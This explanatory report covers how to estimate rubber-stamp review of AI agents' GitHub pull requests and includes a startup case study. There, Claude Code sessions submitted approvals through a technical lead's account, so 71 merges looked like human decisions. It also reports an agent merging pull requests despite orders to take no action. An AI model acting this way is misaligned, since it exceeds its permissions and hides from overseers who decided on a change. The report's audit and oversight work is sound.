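A person may approve a pull request on GitHub after an hour of careful reading or with a single click. A review is substantive if the reviewer examined the change closely enough that the review could have altered the outcome. An approval is a rubber stamp if the reviewer didn't look closely enough to have caught a serious fault. GitHub doesn't record how long reviewers spend reading, so analysts have to infer it from timing, comments and later edits. All of these can mislead, so it is best to combine several into a rule, test the rule on a sample of reviews judged by hand, and correct the count for the rule's errors.

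### How thorough review was before agents

Review was often brief long before agents wrote code, so a short review of an agent's work isn't in itself a sign of decline. *Modern Code Review*, a 2018 case study of Google by Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, is the best-known description of review at a large company and used logs of 9 million reviewed changes. The median change altered only 24 lines, and fewer than a quarter of changes had more than one reviewer. *Code Reviews at Google are lightweight and fast* puts the typical review time at about four hours, with small changes taking under an hour and larger ones about five. Google's reviews were fast largely because the changes were small, so the same speed on an agent's 900-line pull request could indicate a rubber stamp.

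Doğan and Tüzün (2022), in *Towards a taxonomy of code review smells*, defined seven bad review practices and found at least one of them in 72.2% of 226,292 reviews from eight open-source projects. The seven include "looks good to me" reviews, but also very slow reviews and oversized changes, so the 72.2% is not an estimate of rubber-stamping.

Older research also links the quality of review to the quality of the code. Farrag summarises studies in which code had more defects after release when review coverage was low or when a high share of reviewers lacked expertise in the code. At Microsoft, the hardest part of reviewing was understanding the change. The share of useful comments there rose over a reviewer's first year and fell as changes touched more files. *On The Effect Of Code Review On Code Smells* (Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 21,000 reviews in seven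 Java projects and found that design problems were more likely to become less severe when reviews were active and had good participation. These are correlations, and teams that review carefully may also write code more carefully.

Most defects that reviewers found in these older studies made code harder to understand or change but did not affect how it behaved. A review that finds no bugs may therefore still be a good one.

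### Timing and volume

Comparing a pull request's time from opening to approval with the size of the change can expose approvals that came too quickly for anyone to have read the code. An old industry rule of thumb is that reviewers who read more than about 500 lines an hour start to miss defects. At that speed, 900 lines take nearly two hours, so an approval after two minutes is suspicious. An approval after two days doesn't show that anyone read the code, because the pull request may have sat unopened until the last minute. A count based on timing therefore includes only the most blatant rubber stamps.

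It can also flag careful reviewers by mistake. A colleague may have read the code before the pull request was opened, or may be approving it again after a trivial update. One of the two engineers at Manji's startup said approving an unchanged diff again took "close to zero effort". To reduce these errors, an analyst can measure review time from when the author marks the pull request as ready or pushes the version the reviewer approved, whichever is later. The size should include only lines the reviewer hadn't already approved and leave out files that a program generated.

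A low ratio of review time to change size can't by itself show whether a team reviews more efficiently or has stopped reading the code. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, treat a low ratio as a good result. They studied 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects and measured "review efficiency" as the days from opening to decision divided by thousands of changed lines, so lower values counted as more efficient. In two of the three groups of projects they identified, reviews that an AI agent started were faster than reviews by people alone, but the quality of review was no better.

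Counting each reviewer's approvals per day can reveal people who approve more than they could read. At Manji's startup, the median was 6.5 on days when a reviewer approved anything, whereas the median developer at Google reviewed about four changes a week. The startup's figure leaves out days without approvals, which exaggerates the contrast. Counting lines is better than counting approvals because changes vary in size. At 500 lines an hour, reviewing ten 24-line changes takes about half an hour, while reviewing six 900-line changes takes almost eleven hours.

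A count of approvals will wrongly flag someone who reviews many small changes, or who reads code all week and submits all their reviews on Friday. It will miss someone who approves one huge change a day without reading it. Repeat approvals also inflate the count. At the startup, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals on 84 pull requests because the code had changed, and reviewers then approved nearly all of those pull requests again.

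### Comments, objections and edits

A comment on a particular line is good evidence that someone looked at that line, but a lack of line comments is very weak evidence of a rubber stamp. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found no review comments on 90.6% of agents' pull requests, so a rule that treated every approval without a line comment as a rubber stamp would flag far too many approvals.

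Many comments also contain no review. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) collected 9,403 comments on agents' accepted pull requests. After the researchers removed bots' comments, text that wasn't in English, and replies such as "LGTM" ("looks good to me"), only 2,735 remained. The language filter presumably removed some real reviews too, so an analyst who copies the method should translate comments in other languages instead of removing them.

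Comments per line of code can also mislead, because the rate falls when people submit more code, even if reviewers write as many comments as before. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) counted people's line comments per thousand changed lines in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level on pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% on the others. But regular contributors were also submitting more code, with a median increase of 183%. The same number of comments spread over that much more code would have brought the rate down to 35%, so reviewers may be commenting as much as ever.

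The content of review comments can reveal more than their number. In one of Farrag's examples, a reviewer of an agent's documentation change suggested highlighting a different function, defined in a file the pull request didn't touch. That reviewer evidently knew the project. Farrag's software found references to existing code outside the change in 6.5% of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests. Such a reference is a useful sign of depth, but most good comments don't need one. These references were also more common in larger projects, so comparing raw rates between projects of different sizes would be unfair.

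A formal request for changes shows that a reviewer objected to something. Reviewers at Manji's startup requested changes on 2.7% of pull requests before the approval rule came into force and 5.2% after. A low rate makes rubber-stamping look more common than it is, because people also object in ordinary comments or attach conditions to an approval. One engineer found a real problem in two agent-built pull requests and approved them "with one precondition". GitHub recorded plain approvals, and both changes were merged without the condition being met.

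It also helps to check how often reviewers withhold approval. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared performance fixes by agents and people in the same repositories. Someone other than the author approved 24% of the agents' closed fixes and 41% of people's, and about 95% of the approved fixes in each group were merged. In the crewAI project, people other than the author approved 31 of 283 agent pull requests and 205 of 284 human ones. Reviewers who approved everything automatically wouldn't produce such a gap. Some of the unapproved pull requests may have been ignored, though, so the gap doesn't show that anyone read them carefully.

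A change to the code after a comment is the best single sign of a substantive review, because it shows that the review altered the outcome. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) traced 278,790 conversations about specific lines in 300 projects, and counted a change only if it addressed a comment and survived into the merged code. When people reviewed human-written code, 47.6% of conversations led to such a change straight after the reviewer's first comments, compared with 17.5% when they reviewed agent-written code. Two-thirds of the conversations about agents' code continued, usually with a reply from the agent, and some led to changes later, so the lower figure doesn't mean that agents ignored people.

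Checking whether code changed after review misses reviews that stopped a bad change. If a comment persuades the team to close a pull request, this method records no change. It also gives a corrected typo the same weight as a repaired security hole, so an analyst should separate trivial edits from serious ones.

### Why long review text has lost value

A long, specific review used to be fairly good evidence of effort, because someone had to understand the code to write it. Now an agent can produce one in seconds. At Manji's startup, an engineer's account gave eight approvals in ten minutes, each with several hundred characters of text. One engineer there said that agents "read the diff, run the tests and checks, and draft the review", after which the engineer checks the findings and the wording before posting. That may be a real review, but the length of the text doesn't show how much the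 engineer did. A rule that rewards length will count rubber stamps as substantive, and this will happen more often as more reviewers use agents.

Some projects now ask AI reviewers to disclose how they were instructed. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), which collected hidden text aimed at AI on GitHub, found an example in a pull request from the software company PostHog. The text asked any agent contributing a review to add a short note saying whether its human user had given it only a generic instruction to review. The request is sensible, but it works only if the agent complies and nobody deletes the note.

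The style of a comment may hint at who drafted it. In the conversations Zhong and colleagues studied, AI reviewers' comments were much harder to read than people's. At least 87% of the AI comments pointed out a weakness and proposed a fix without asking a question, compared with about 31% of the human comments. But a reviewer can tell an agent to write plainly and ask questions, so style is a poor basis for accusing anyone.

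Evidence that someone checked the change against something outside it has been more reliable. At the startup, one engineer ran a test five times on their own machine and saw it fail three times, although the automated checks had passed. Both engineers said review had mattered most when they tested a change this way and least when they only read the diff. An analyst can sometimes verify such a claim from logs or from the fix that followed. But an agent could have run the test, so the claim shows that a check took place, not that a person did it.

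### What people write on agents' pull requests

People comment differently on agents' pull requests than on other people's. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found that people took part in about 30% of each in matched repositories. It also used software to sort their comments into three categories. A comment counted as steering if it combined an agent's name with a command such as "fix" or "rebase", as automation if it triggered tests or other tools, and as "human review" otherwise.

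| People's comments in matched repositories | On agents' pull requests | On people's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Steering an agent | 1,647 (26%) | 72 (1.6%) |
| Automation | 543 (9%) | 212 (5%) |
| "Human review" | 4,164 (66%) | 4,128 (94%) |
| Total | 6,354 | 4,412 |

The last category is much broader than its name suggests and includes "lgtm", "done", "thanks" and notices that someone is about to merge. The researchers had tried to separate such remarks from real evaluation, but their annotators disagreed too often. Zhong and colleagues also dropped the distinction in their study of 1.02 million pull requests, adapting six of Doğan and Tüzün's seven bad practices but not the "looks good to me" review. Rubber-stamping is evidently hard to identify from comments, and neither study establishes how common it is.

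Steering isn't necessarily shallow either. Whoever wrote "@copilot fix the null check in the payment handler" had probably read the code, but someone could write "@copilot fix the tests" without reading any of it. The 26% and 66% figures are therefore not the shares of comments without and with review.

People participated at equal rates in pull requests written by agents and by people, but they left fewer "human review" comments on the agents' work. On pull requests where a person commented, the average was 1.4 such comments if an agent was the author and 2.4 if a person was. Some of the missing evaluation may have taken the form of steering, and the study didn't adjust for the size of the changes.

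In the conversations that Zhong and colleagues traced, reviewers asked questions to understand the code in 31% of those about human-written code and 17% of those about agents' code. They made a suggestion without asking a question or explaining what was wrong in 11.7% of conversations about human-written code and 32.6% of those about agents' code. Reviewers seem to question agents less often than they question colleagues, and to give agents more instructions. That is reasonable, since a colleague can explain why they wrote something, but reviewers also find out what they have misunderstood by asking questions.

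The same study found that conversations had 11.8% more rounds when people reviewed agents' code. This could suggest closer scrutiny, but the increase is only about a fifth of a comment per conversation, and some of the extra rounds are wasted. In one 16-turn exchange, an agent offered to make a separate pull request, then said it couldn't create one. The comparison rests on 6,519 conversations about agents' code, only 2.3% of the total. Some of the "human-written" code was probably agents' work too, because the researchers identified agents only by their accounts.

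In *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, Haider and Zimmermann (2026) used an AI model to label about 19,000 line comments on agents' pull requests by subject.

| Theme | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Features, logic and correctness | 38.5% |
| Restructuring and simplifying code | 14.0% |
| Documentation | 11.4% |
| Style and formatting | 10.3% |
| Undoing a change | 10.0% |
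| Security | 2.9% |

Security was the main theme in 5.6% of rejected pull requests that had comments and 3.1% of accepted ones. Documentation was the main theme in 6.4% of the rejected ones and 12.5% of the accepted ones. Haider and Zimmermann suggest that reviewers are willing to help polish a change once its core logic is sound.

These shares are a poor guide to what people care about, because the paper doesn't mention removing bots' comments. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found that AI wrote 72% of all review comments in the same collection of popular projects, so the themes may largely reflect what AI reviewers tend to comment on. The labels are also only fairly reliable, since they matched a single human annotator's labels 79% of the time.

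### What reviewers say they trust

Reviewers report being harder on AI pull requests than on human ones. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about both.

| Reviewers' answers | Human pull requests | AI pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Would block approval if still uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning through critical cases themselves is sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
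| Would pause the review if ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

About 65% also said they start with less trust in AI pull requests. They relied less on the author's track record and more on the expertise of the person who prompted the AI and on whether the change was small.

Reviewers may not behave the way their survey answers suggest. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labelled as written by a person or an AI. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. The survey asked people to compare the two kinds of pull request, which may have encouraged them to report a difference. Its results are best treated as evidence of what reviewers think they should do.

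*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same survey, looks at which AI pull requests reviewers consider worth their time. Respondents wanted a limited scope, a rationale based on the project, evidence beyond automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility after the merge. If reviewers filter this way, the pull requests they review are easier than average, and some approvals are quick because a person had already done the hard checking.

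### Building a scoring rule

A rule can combine the signals by scoring each approval, adding points for signs of a rubber stamp and subtracting points for signs of a substantive review. The points and thresholds below are illustrative.

| Signal | Points |
|---|---|
| Approved so fast that reading would have needed over 1,000 lines an hour | +2 |
| The reviewer approved more than 4,000 lines that day | +1 |
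| The reviewer wrote nothing, or only an acknowledgement | +1 |
| The reviewer had requested changes | −2 |
| A non-trivial code change followed the reviewer's comment | −2 |
| A comment refers to a test result or to code outside the change | −1 |

Suppose the rule flags any approval with three points or more. Ben approves 900 lines six minutes after the pull request is ready, writes "lgtm", and approves 5,000 lines in total that day. His approval gets four points, so the rule flags it. If he had instead found a bug that the author then fixed, the approval would get one point and the rule would not flag it. The length of his text doesn't affect the score in either case.

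To test the rule, two people independently read a sample of approvals along with the code and discussion. They judge whether each reviewer looked closely enough to have caught a serious fault, with "can't tell" as an option. If they often disagree, the definition needs more work before anyone calculates a rate. The sample must be separate from any reviews used to choose the points, or the rule will look better than it is.

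The labels provide two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of rubber stamps that the rule flags, and specificity is the share of substantive reviews that it leaves alone. The share that the rule flags is a mixture of real rubber stamps and false alarms, and rearranging that relationship gives the corrected share:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the rule flags 20% of approvals and has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, the estimated share of rubber stamps is (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1), or about 14%. Out of 1,000 approvals, about 143 are rubber stamps. The rule flags about 114 of them, along with 86 of the 857 substantive reviews. More than four in ten flags are therefore wrong, so the rule can help estimate a team's rate but should not be used to discipline individuals.

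### Errors in the correction

The corrected share depends heavily on specificity. If the labelled sample contains 100 substantive reviews and the rule leaves 90 unflagged, the 95% interval for specificity runs from about 0.83 to 0.94. The corrected share could then be from 4% to 19%, even if the sensitivity were known exactly. If the formula gives a negative share, at least one of the inputs is wrong.

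In the example, a random sample of 200 approvals would include only about 29 rubber stamps. Labeling 100 flagged and 100 unflagged approvals instead would find about 57 among the flagged and 4 among the unflagged, but the analyst would then have to weight the counts. Each flagged approval in that sample represents two in the full set and each unflagged one represents eight, so the rule caught 114 rubber stamps and missed 32, a sensitivity of 78%. Without the weights, sensitivity would come out at 93% (57 of 61) and specificity at 69%, and the corrected share would be negative.

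*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* reports that its software caught 95% of steering comments, based on a check of 800 comments drawn in fixed numbers from each predicted category. But 10 of the 400 comments the software had labelled "human review" were really steering. If the same 2.5% error rate applied to the 4,128 "human review" comments on people's pull requests, about 103 of them would be mislabelled steering comments, more than the roughly 68 that the software correctly found there. The software would then have caught only about 40% of the steering comments on people's pull requests, and the steering share would be about 4% instead of 1.6%. That is still far below the 26% on agents' pull requests, so the main finding would still hold.

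Sensitivity and specificity can also change over time. Suppose rubber-stamping rises to 30% of approvals, while the rule's sensitivity drops from 0.8 to 0.4 because reviewers have begun to use agents that write convincing comments. The rule would flag 19% of approvals. An analyst who kept using the old sensitivity would estimate that 13% of approvals were rubber stamps, slightly less than before, although the true share had doubled. Analysts therefore need newly labelled reviews for each period, especially after a team adopts a new review tool.

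### Planted faults and interviews

The labellers rely on much the same record as the rule. In that record, someone who read every line and approved without comment looks the same as someone who only clicked "approve", and an agent's well-written review looks like a person's. Sensitivity and specificity therefore measure how well the rule agrees with the labellers, not how well it identifies what the reviewer did, and labelling a larger sample doesn't fix this.

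Planting bugs is a more direct test. A company adds known bugs to some pull requests, has them reviewed as usual, and removes the bugs before anything merges. Careful reviewers miss bugs too, so the company also needs to give the same bugs to people who have been told to read closely. If the close readers catch 70%, ordinary reviewers catch 30%, and rubber-stampers catch none, then ordinary reviewers were reading closely in about 43% of cases. This estimate applies only to the kind of bug planted. If reviewers catch 6 of 20 planted bugs, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 15% to 52%. Reviewers should know that the company runs such tests, though knowing may make them more careful than usual. Nobody should run these tests on an open-source project without the maintainers' consent.

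Interviews can distinguish a reviewer who read a change carefully but left no comments from one who only clicked approve. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of AI research to explain it at short notice, without an AI's help. The auditors check whether the team understood the work when they approved it, and a failed audit pauses any release that depends on that work. The same method would work for code reviewers, with auditors asking what the change does, how it could fail, and what the reviewer checked.

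| Share of work that would fail an audit | Random audits needed for a 90% chance of finding a failure | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 9 | 17 |

These sample sizes are enough to detect a problem but too small to measure how common it is. If 4 of 17 audits fail, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 47%. The audits are also untested in practice, and each could take up to ninety minutes of several people's time. They suit a small random sample of important changes, and their results could serve as better labels for the scoring rule than anything in GitHub's record.

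## Establishing whether a person or an agent gave the approval

Judging how closely a reviewer read a change only makes sense if the reviewer was a person. An agent with access to a developer's GitHub login can approve pull requests with it, and GitHub records the approval as the developer's. Manji measured how often this happened at Bashi AI, the fintech startup where agents had a part in 84% of merged pull requests. Excluding dependency bots' updates, all 263 merges into the company's main branch over two weeks in October 2026 had a valid approval. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using the account of Manji, the technical lead. Even Manji can't establish who decided to accept those changes, so it would be wrong to report them as merges without a human decision.

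### How agents came to submit approvals

Bashi AI handles confidential financial documents and was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines how a company protects its customers' data. One SOC 2 criterion, CC8.1, calls for a company to authorise, test and approve changes. It doesn't require a second person to review each one, but Bashi AI chose to offer approvals from someone other than the author as evidence that it met the criterion. This is a form of separation of duties, the principle that nobody should be able to both make and approve a change.

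One of Manji's Claude Code sessions coordinated the work and ran the merges, another reviewed the two engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and the rest mostly wrote code. They all used Manji's GitHub login because no agent had its own account. The engineers' sessions likewise used the engineers' accounts.

To find out which approvals came from agents, Manji searched the saved transcripts of about 2,200 sessions for commands that approve or merge a pull request. Manji then matched each command to the GitHub event that followed it, allowing ten minutes for a direct command and four hours for a script that waited for tests. A hand check of 30 matches found one error. Claude Code deletes its transcripts after about 30 days, so a company that wants to repeat this has to start saving them in advance.

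Between 28 September and 16 October, the lead's account approved 86 pull requests from the engineers, and sessions submitted all of those approvals. Most came from a script that approved a pull request only if all tests on its head commit had passed. Sessions also issued or scheduled at least 286 of the 317 merges that GitHub attributes to the lead.

The table covers the merges into the main branch from 3 October, when the team began to enforce its approval rule without exceptions.

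| Account that opened the pull request | Account that gave the only valid approval | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| The lead's | An engineer's | 185 |
| An engineer's | The other engineer's | 7 |
| An engineer's | The lead's, submitted by an agent | 71 |

Since authors can't approve their own pull requests, the lead's account could approve only the 78 that the engineers' accounts had opened. It gave the only valid approval on 71 of those, or 91%. Across all pull requests, the figure is only 27% because the lead's account opened most of them, and those needed an engineer's approval.

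In 57 of the 71 cases, the change also carried an agent marker. An agent worked on the code and an agent submitted the approval, but GitHub recorded one person approving another's work.

Agents may have submitted more than 71 of the approvals, since Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers. The number of merges without a human decision is even less certain. Manji made some decisions and had a session relay them, and left others to sessions told to review critically, but kept no record of which were which. Anywhere from none to all of the 71 may have had no human decision.

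### The approval-and-test check

Manji also tested whether each merge had the evidence that the company's rule was supposed to guarantee. The check uses only GitHub's records and works the same way for every merged pull request:

1. Note the author, the head commit and the time of the merge.
2. Look for an approval of that exact commit, given before the merge by an account other than the author's. It must be that reviewer's latest review before the merge, and nobody may have dismissed it.
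3. Find every run of the required test on the same commit that started before the merge. Take the one that started last, which must have succeeded and finished before the merge.
4. Pass the merge if it meets both conditions. Otherwise, record which one failed and why.

GitHub's API returns only the latest attempt of each test by default, so the analyst has to request all attempts. Otherwise, a successful rerun after the merge could hide an earlier failure. Checking all 786 pull requests took about a thousand API requests, few enough for a team to repeat the check on a schedule.

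In the invented cases below, Ana merges head commit `b22` at 14:00. Ben is the reviewer, and `a11` is an earlier version.

| Approval | Required test on `b22` | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ben approves `b22` at 13:40 | Passes, 13:45 to 13:50 | Pass |
| Ben approves `a11` at 13:20 | Passes, 13:45 to 13:50 | Fail: approval names an older version |
| Ben approves `b22` at 14:20 | Passes, 13:45 to 13:50 | Fail: approval came after the merge |
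| Ben approves `b22` at 13:40 | Passes, 13:55 to 14:05 | Fail: test was still running |
| An agent approves `b22` through Ben's account at 13:40 | Passes, 13:45 to 13:50 | Pass |

A pass proves that another account had approved the exact version Ana merged, and that the required test had already succeeded on it. It doesn't prove that a person made the decision or read the code, as the last row shows. It also doesn't prove that the test was any good. Bashi AI reorganised its required test on 7 October but kept the name, so passes before and after that date refer to slightly different tests.

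An analyst who reuses the check should also exclude approvals from bot accounts in the second step. Manji's version only requires the approving account to be different from the author's, so an approval from Copilot would pass.

Manji's results show how much the evidence improved once the team enforced its rule.

| Period and destination | Merges | Head commit approved in time | Test passed in time | Both |
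|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July to 27 September, all branches | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| 28 September to 2 October, all branches | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
| 3 to 16 October, main branch | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 |
| 3 to 16 October, other branches | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the first period the tests nearly always passed in time, but approval was missing. Those merges broke no rule, because the team hadn't yet adopted one. Of the 18 failures in the second period, 14 received approval after the merge and four never did. An auditor may treat those two groups differently, since a company can have an emergency procedure that allows approval afterwards.

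Agents could also change the rules they worked under, so a team in this position needs the check because it can't assume that GitHub enforced the rule on every merge. The team's own log was unreliable as well. On 1 October it recorded four merges as passing their tests, although three had failed the required test and the fourth had no run that started before the merge. The script that merged them had read each pull request's overall status instead of the result of the required test.

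### What one approval can stand for

In accounts of their own work, Manji and the engineers describe at least four ways an approval came about. GitHub records all of them as `APPROVED`.

| How the approval came about | Who read the code | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer reads the change and approves it | The engineer | The engineer |
| Agents review the change and the engineer checks their findings | Agents, and the engineer in part | The engineer |
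| Manji decides and a session submits the approval | A session, and possibly Manji | Manji |
| Manji leaves the matter to a session | A session | The session |

It is hard to choose between such explanations for the eight long reviews that one engineer's account submitted within ten minutes. On 14 October, agents had built a redesign of the product's web pages as a chain of eight pull requests, each based on the one before, and the engineer's account had approved them all by 17:15. The engineer could have spent the afternoon reading and then posted the reviews together. Agents could also have read the pull requests and drafted the reviews, with the engineer checking the drafts closely, briefly or not at all. The times and text of the reviews are consistent with all of these possibilities.

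Minutes later, an agent combined the chain into its first pull request by merging the other seven in 58 seconds. It merged six of them with approvals of older versions, before the tests on the new versions had started. These six are the failures in the last row of the results table. They broke no rule, because the company required approval only for merges into its main and production branches. The combined change was 1,325 lines in 56 files. GitHub cancelled the earlier approval of the first pull request, and the engineer's account approved the new version at 17:51, before it reached the main branch.

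That last approval is valid evidence for the whole change, but it doesn't show whether the engineer reviewed all of it. Having approved the parts, the engineer may have checked only that they fitted together, which could be reasonable but is a different task from reading 1,325 lines.

Manji asked both engineers how far they agreed with three statements, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | First engineer | Second engineer |
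|---|---|---|
| I read every changed line of agent-built pull requests | 3 | 4 |
| Reviewing them takes the same effort as reviewing a colleague's | 3 | 4 |
| I know when an agent prepared a pull request opened from someone else's account | 2 | 3 |

One engineer usually reads "a good part of the diff, but not every line". They rely on review agents for the line-by-line reading but still decide whether to block a change. Another looks at the tests the agent wrote and checks for needless complexity. If both approve the same pull request, the record will show two approvals of the same kind, although the reviewers examined different things.

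The first engineer's method puts a person in charge of the decision, which Manji can't establish for the 71 approvals from the lead's account. But someone who checks an agent's findings may miss whatever the agent missed.

### GitHub's rules on approvals from software

The worry that software could satisfy an approval rule is older than coding agents. GitHub (2022) introduced a setting to stop its automation service, Actions, from satisfying these rules, because a developer could use Actions to merge a change that no other user had reviewed. At first, GitHub still let approvals from Actions count by default, to avoid breaking existing workflows.

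Copilot's approvals are off by default. According to GitHub, an enterprise can forbid them or let its organisations decide, and an organisation can pass the decision on to its repositories. An auditor therefore has to check the settings at all three levels.

Even where these approvals are off, every Copilot review includes an "approval assessment" of whether the change is ready, which doesn't affect the merge rules. An analyst who searches review text for words such as "approve" could easily count this assessment as an approval, so relying on the review's state is safer.

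Copilot's approvals are easy to identify because they come from its own account. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) also announced explicit fields that let programs identify its reviews and comments. An analyst can remove Copilot's approvals in one step, but removing those that agents submitted at Bashi AI required transcripts that only the company had.

GitHub recommends adding a human review to Copilot's, probably because Copilot misses many real issues. GitHub estimates that Copilot finds between 57% and 67% of the real issues in a pull request, depending on how thorough a review the user chooses (Releasebot, *GitHub Release Notes*, 2026). The true share is probably lower, because GitHub compared Copilot's findings with those of people and other agents, which leaves out bugs that everyone missed.

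A team that wants approval from both Copilot and a person can require two approvals, since Copilot can supply only one. If Copilot also wrote the change, the person who assigned the task can't supply the required approval, and GitHub states that "another reviewer" must do it. That wording leaves open whether Copilot's reviewing account could be the other reviewer, so a team that uses Copilot to both write and review changes should test this before relying on the rule.

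None of these rules would have affected the 71 approvals at Bashi AI, because the rules apply to software that GitHub can recognise, and GitHub recorded only the technical lead's account.

### Recording who decided

Manji's main proposal is to give agents their own GitHub accounts and let only people approve pull requests. Separate accounts alone aren't enough, because an account that can open pull requests on GitHub can also review them. The rule that counts approvals has to exclude agents. One way is to list only people in the repository's code-owners file, which names those responsible for each part of the code, and to require a code owner's approval. Agents can still comment, but their approvals won't satisfy the rule.

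Charlie Labs, a vendor of coding agents, gives similar advice in its documentation. It adds that approval from any one of the matching owners is enough, so listing even one agent could let a change through without a person's approval. It also tells teams not to give agents administrator rights and to protect people's credentials, because GitHub can't tell when an agent is using them. A people-only list works only if agents can't use those credentials. If Manji's sessions had kept the lead's login, a people-only list that included the lead would have accepted all 71 approvals.

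Written instructions are a poor substitute for permissions. In August, an agent at Bashi AI merged two pull requests even though its orders were to do research and take no action. The team later wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents, but a technical mechanism fully enforced only three of them. The other 42 depended at least partly on a later session reading and following them.

Teams that still want agents to submit approvals on a person's behalf need a separate record of who made each decision and which session carried it out. A record that the agent can write is only the agent's claim, so the person has to confirm the decision through a channel that no agent can use. The simplest way is to click "approve" from a protected account. At Bashi AI, Manji would have had to do this about five times a day, and again whenever a branch changed. That seems manageable, though examining each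 change properly would take much longer than clicking.

For an audit, the team should also save information that GitHub doesn't keep. This table summarizes Manji's guide to the questions an auditor is likely to ask.

| Auditor's question | GitHub's evidence | What remains unknown | What to record as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approved the change? | Account, state and time of the review | Whether a person decided | The decision behind each approval, and any session that submitted it |
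| Was the approved version the one merged? | Commit named in the review, and the head commit | Whether the approval of a combined change covered every part | Approval of the final combination, and the target branch of every merge |
| Did the tests pass first? | Commit, times and result of the test run | What the test contained at that date | A dated list of the test's contents |
| Did anything bypass the process? | Current protection settings | Earlier settings, and merges into unprotected branches | Every change of settings, and separate results for each branch |
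| Who merged it? | Account and time of the merge | Whether an agent did it, and on whose instruction | The session and its instruction |

Without these additions, even a careful auditor could reach the wrong conclusion. In a random sample of 25 of the 263 merges, about seven would rest on approvals that an agent submitted, and all seven would look like decisions by the technical lead. By 16 October, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production, where Manji expects an auditor to look. Manji sensibly proposes to disclose such approvals in the system description that the company gives its auditor, but no auditor has yet said whether that would be enough.

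The remedies are also largely untested. During the study, the company adopted only one item on Manji's checklist, which was to make merge tools read the required test itself. Agents were still using the lead's account three days after the study ended.

### How far one startup generalises

Manji studied one repository and a team of three, and the enforced period lasted two weeks. These limits hardly affect the central finding, because one well-documented case proves that an ordinary approval on GitHub can come from an agent. The same must be possible wherever agents use people's credentials. Manji also cites a project outside Bashi AI that found the same problem in October 2026 and moved its agent to a separate identity.

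The 27% figure is a complete count for one company and doesn't estimate the rate at any other. If the two engineers had approved each other's pull requests, the figure could have been zero with just as many agents at work. In a company where everyone delegated approvals as Manji did, it could have been close to 100%. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the percentage to GitHub as a whole or subtract it from another company's approval rate.

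The study also examined Manji's own work. Manji directed the agents, held the administrator rights and chose which incidents to record, and Claude helped with the analysis and writing. But the main result is embarrassing for a company about to face an audit, so its technical lead had little apparent reason to exaggerate it. An engineer or outsider could strengthen the result by rerunning the check on GitHub's records, but would need the private transcripts to confirm the 71.

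The survey is weaker evidence. Its two respondents were answering their own manager, which may have made them less critical. The first engineer's admission of not reading every line is still believable, because it would have been easier to tell a manager the opposite. Two people's answers can show that some reviewers work in these ways, but not how many. A larger company could ask the same questions about a random sample of recent approvals and compare the answers with the reviewers' local session logs, which Manji didn't have.

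## Measuring whether review keeps pace with the volume of code

Giving agents their own accounts would show who approved a change, but it wouldn't give reviewers more time. At the companies and projects that use agents most, code now arrives faster than people can read it. It is harder to tell whether reviewers have responded by reading less, because a team that approves changes without reading them can clear its queue as quickly as a team with plenty of reviewers.

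In a footnote to *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic puts GitHub commits at about a billion in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. The number of pull requests awaiting review has probably grown less, since each can contain many commits and agents may commit more often than people do.

### Load, waiting time and backlog

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
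| Load per reviewer | Changes and lines submitted in a week, divided by the number of people who review | Shows how much there is to read, not whether anyone read it |
| Waiting time | Time from "ready for review" to the first human review | Falls if people approve without reading |
| Share reviewed within a day | Changes with a human review within 24 hours, divided by all that became ready | Rises if people approve without reading |
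| Open backlog | Changes that are ready but undecided on a given date | Shrinks if people merge or close changes unread |

The median waiting time usually covers only changes that someone has reviewed, so it can fall while the oldest changes are still unreviewed. The share of changes reviewed within a day avoids this problem if the denominator includes changes that nobody has reviewed yet.

Suppose a team has eight reviewers who each spend six hours a week on review, or 48 hours total. In January, the team receives 100 pull requests a week of 200 lines each. At 500 lines an hour, the rule-of-thumb limit for careful reading, reviewing them takes 40 hours. By June, the team receives 150 a week of 400 lines each, which would take 120 hours. The reviewers can either keep reading at the same speed and fall behind, or read faster.

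| | January | June, same reading speed | June, faster reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines submitted per reviewer per week | 2,500 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Lines read per hour | 500 | 500 | 1,250 |
| Pull requests reviewed per week | 100 | 60 | 150 |
| Weekly change in backlog | 0 | +90 | 0 |

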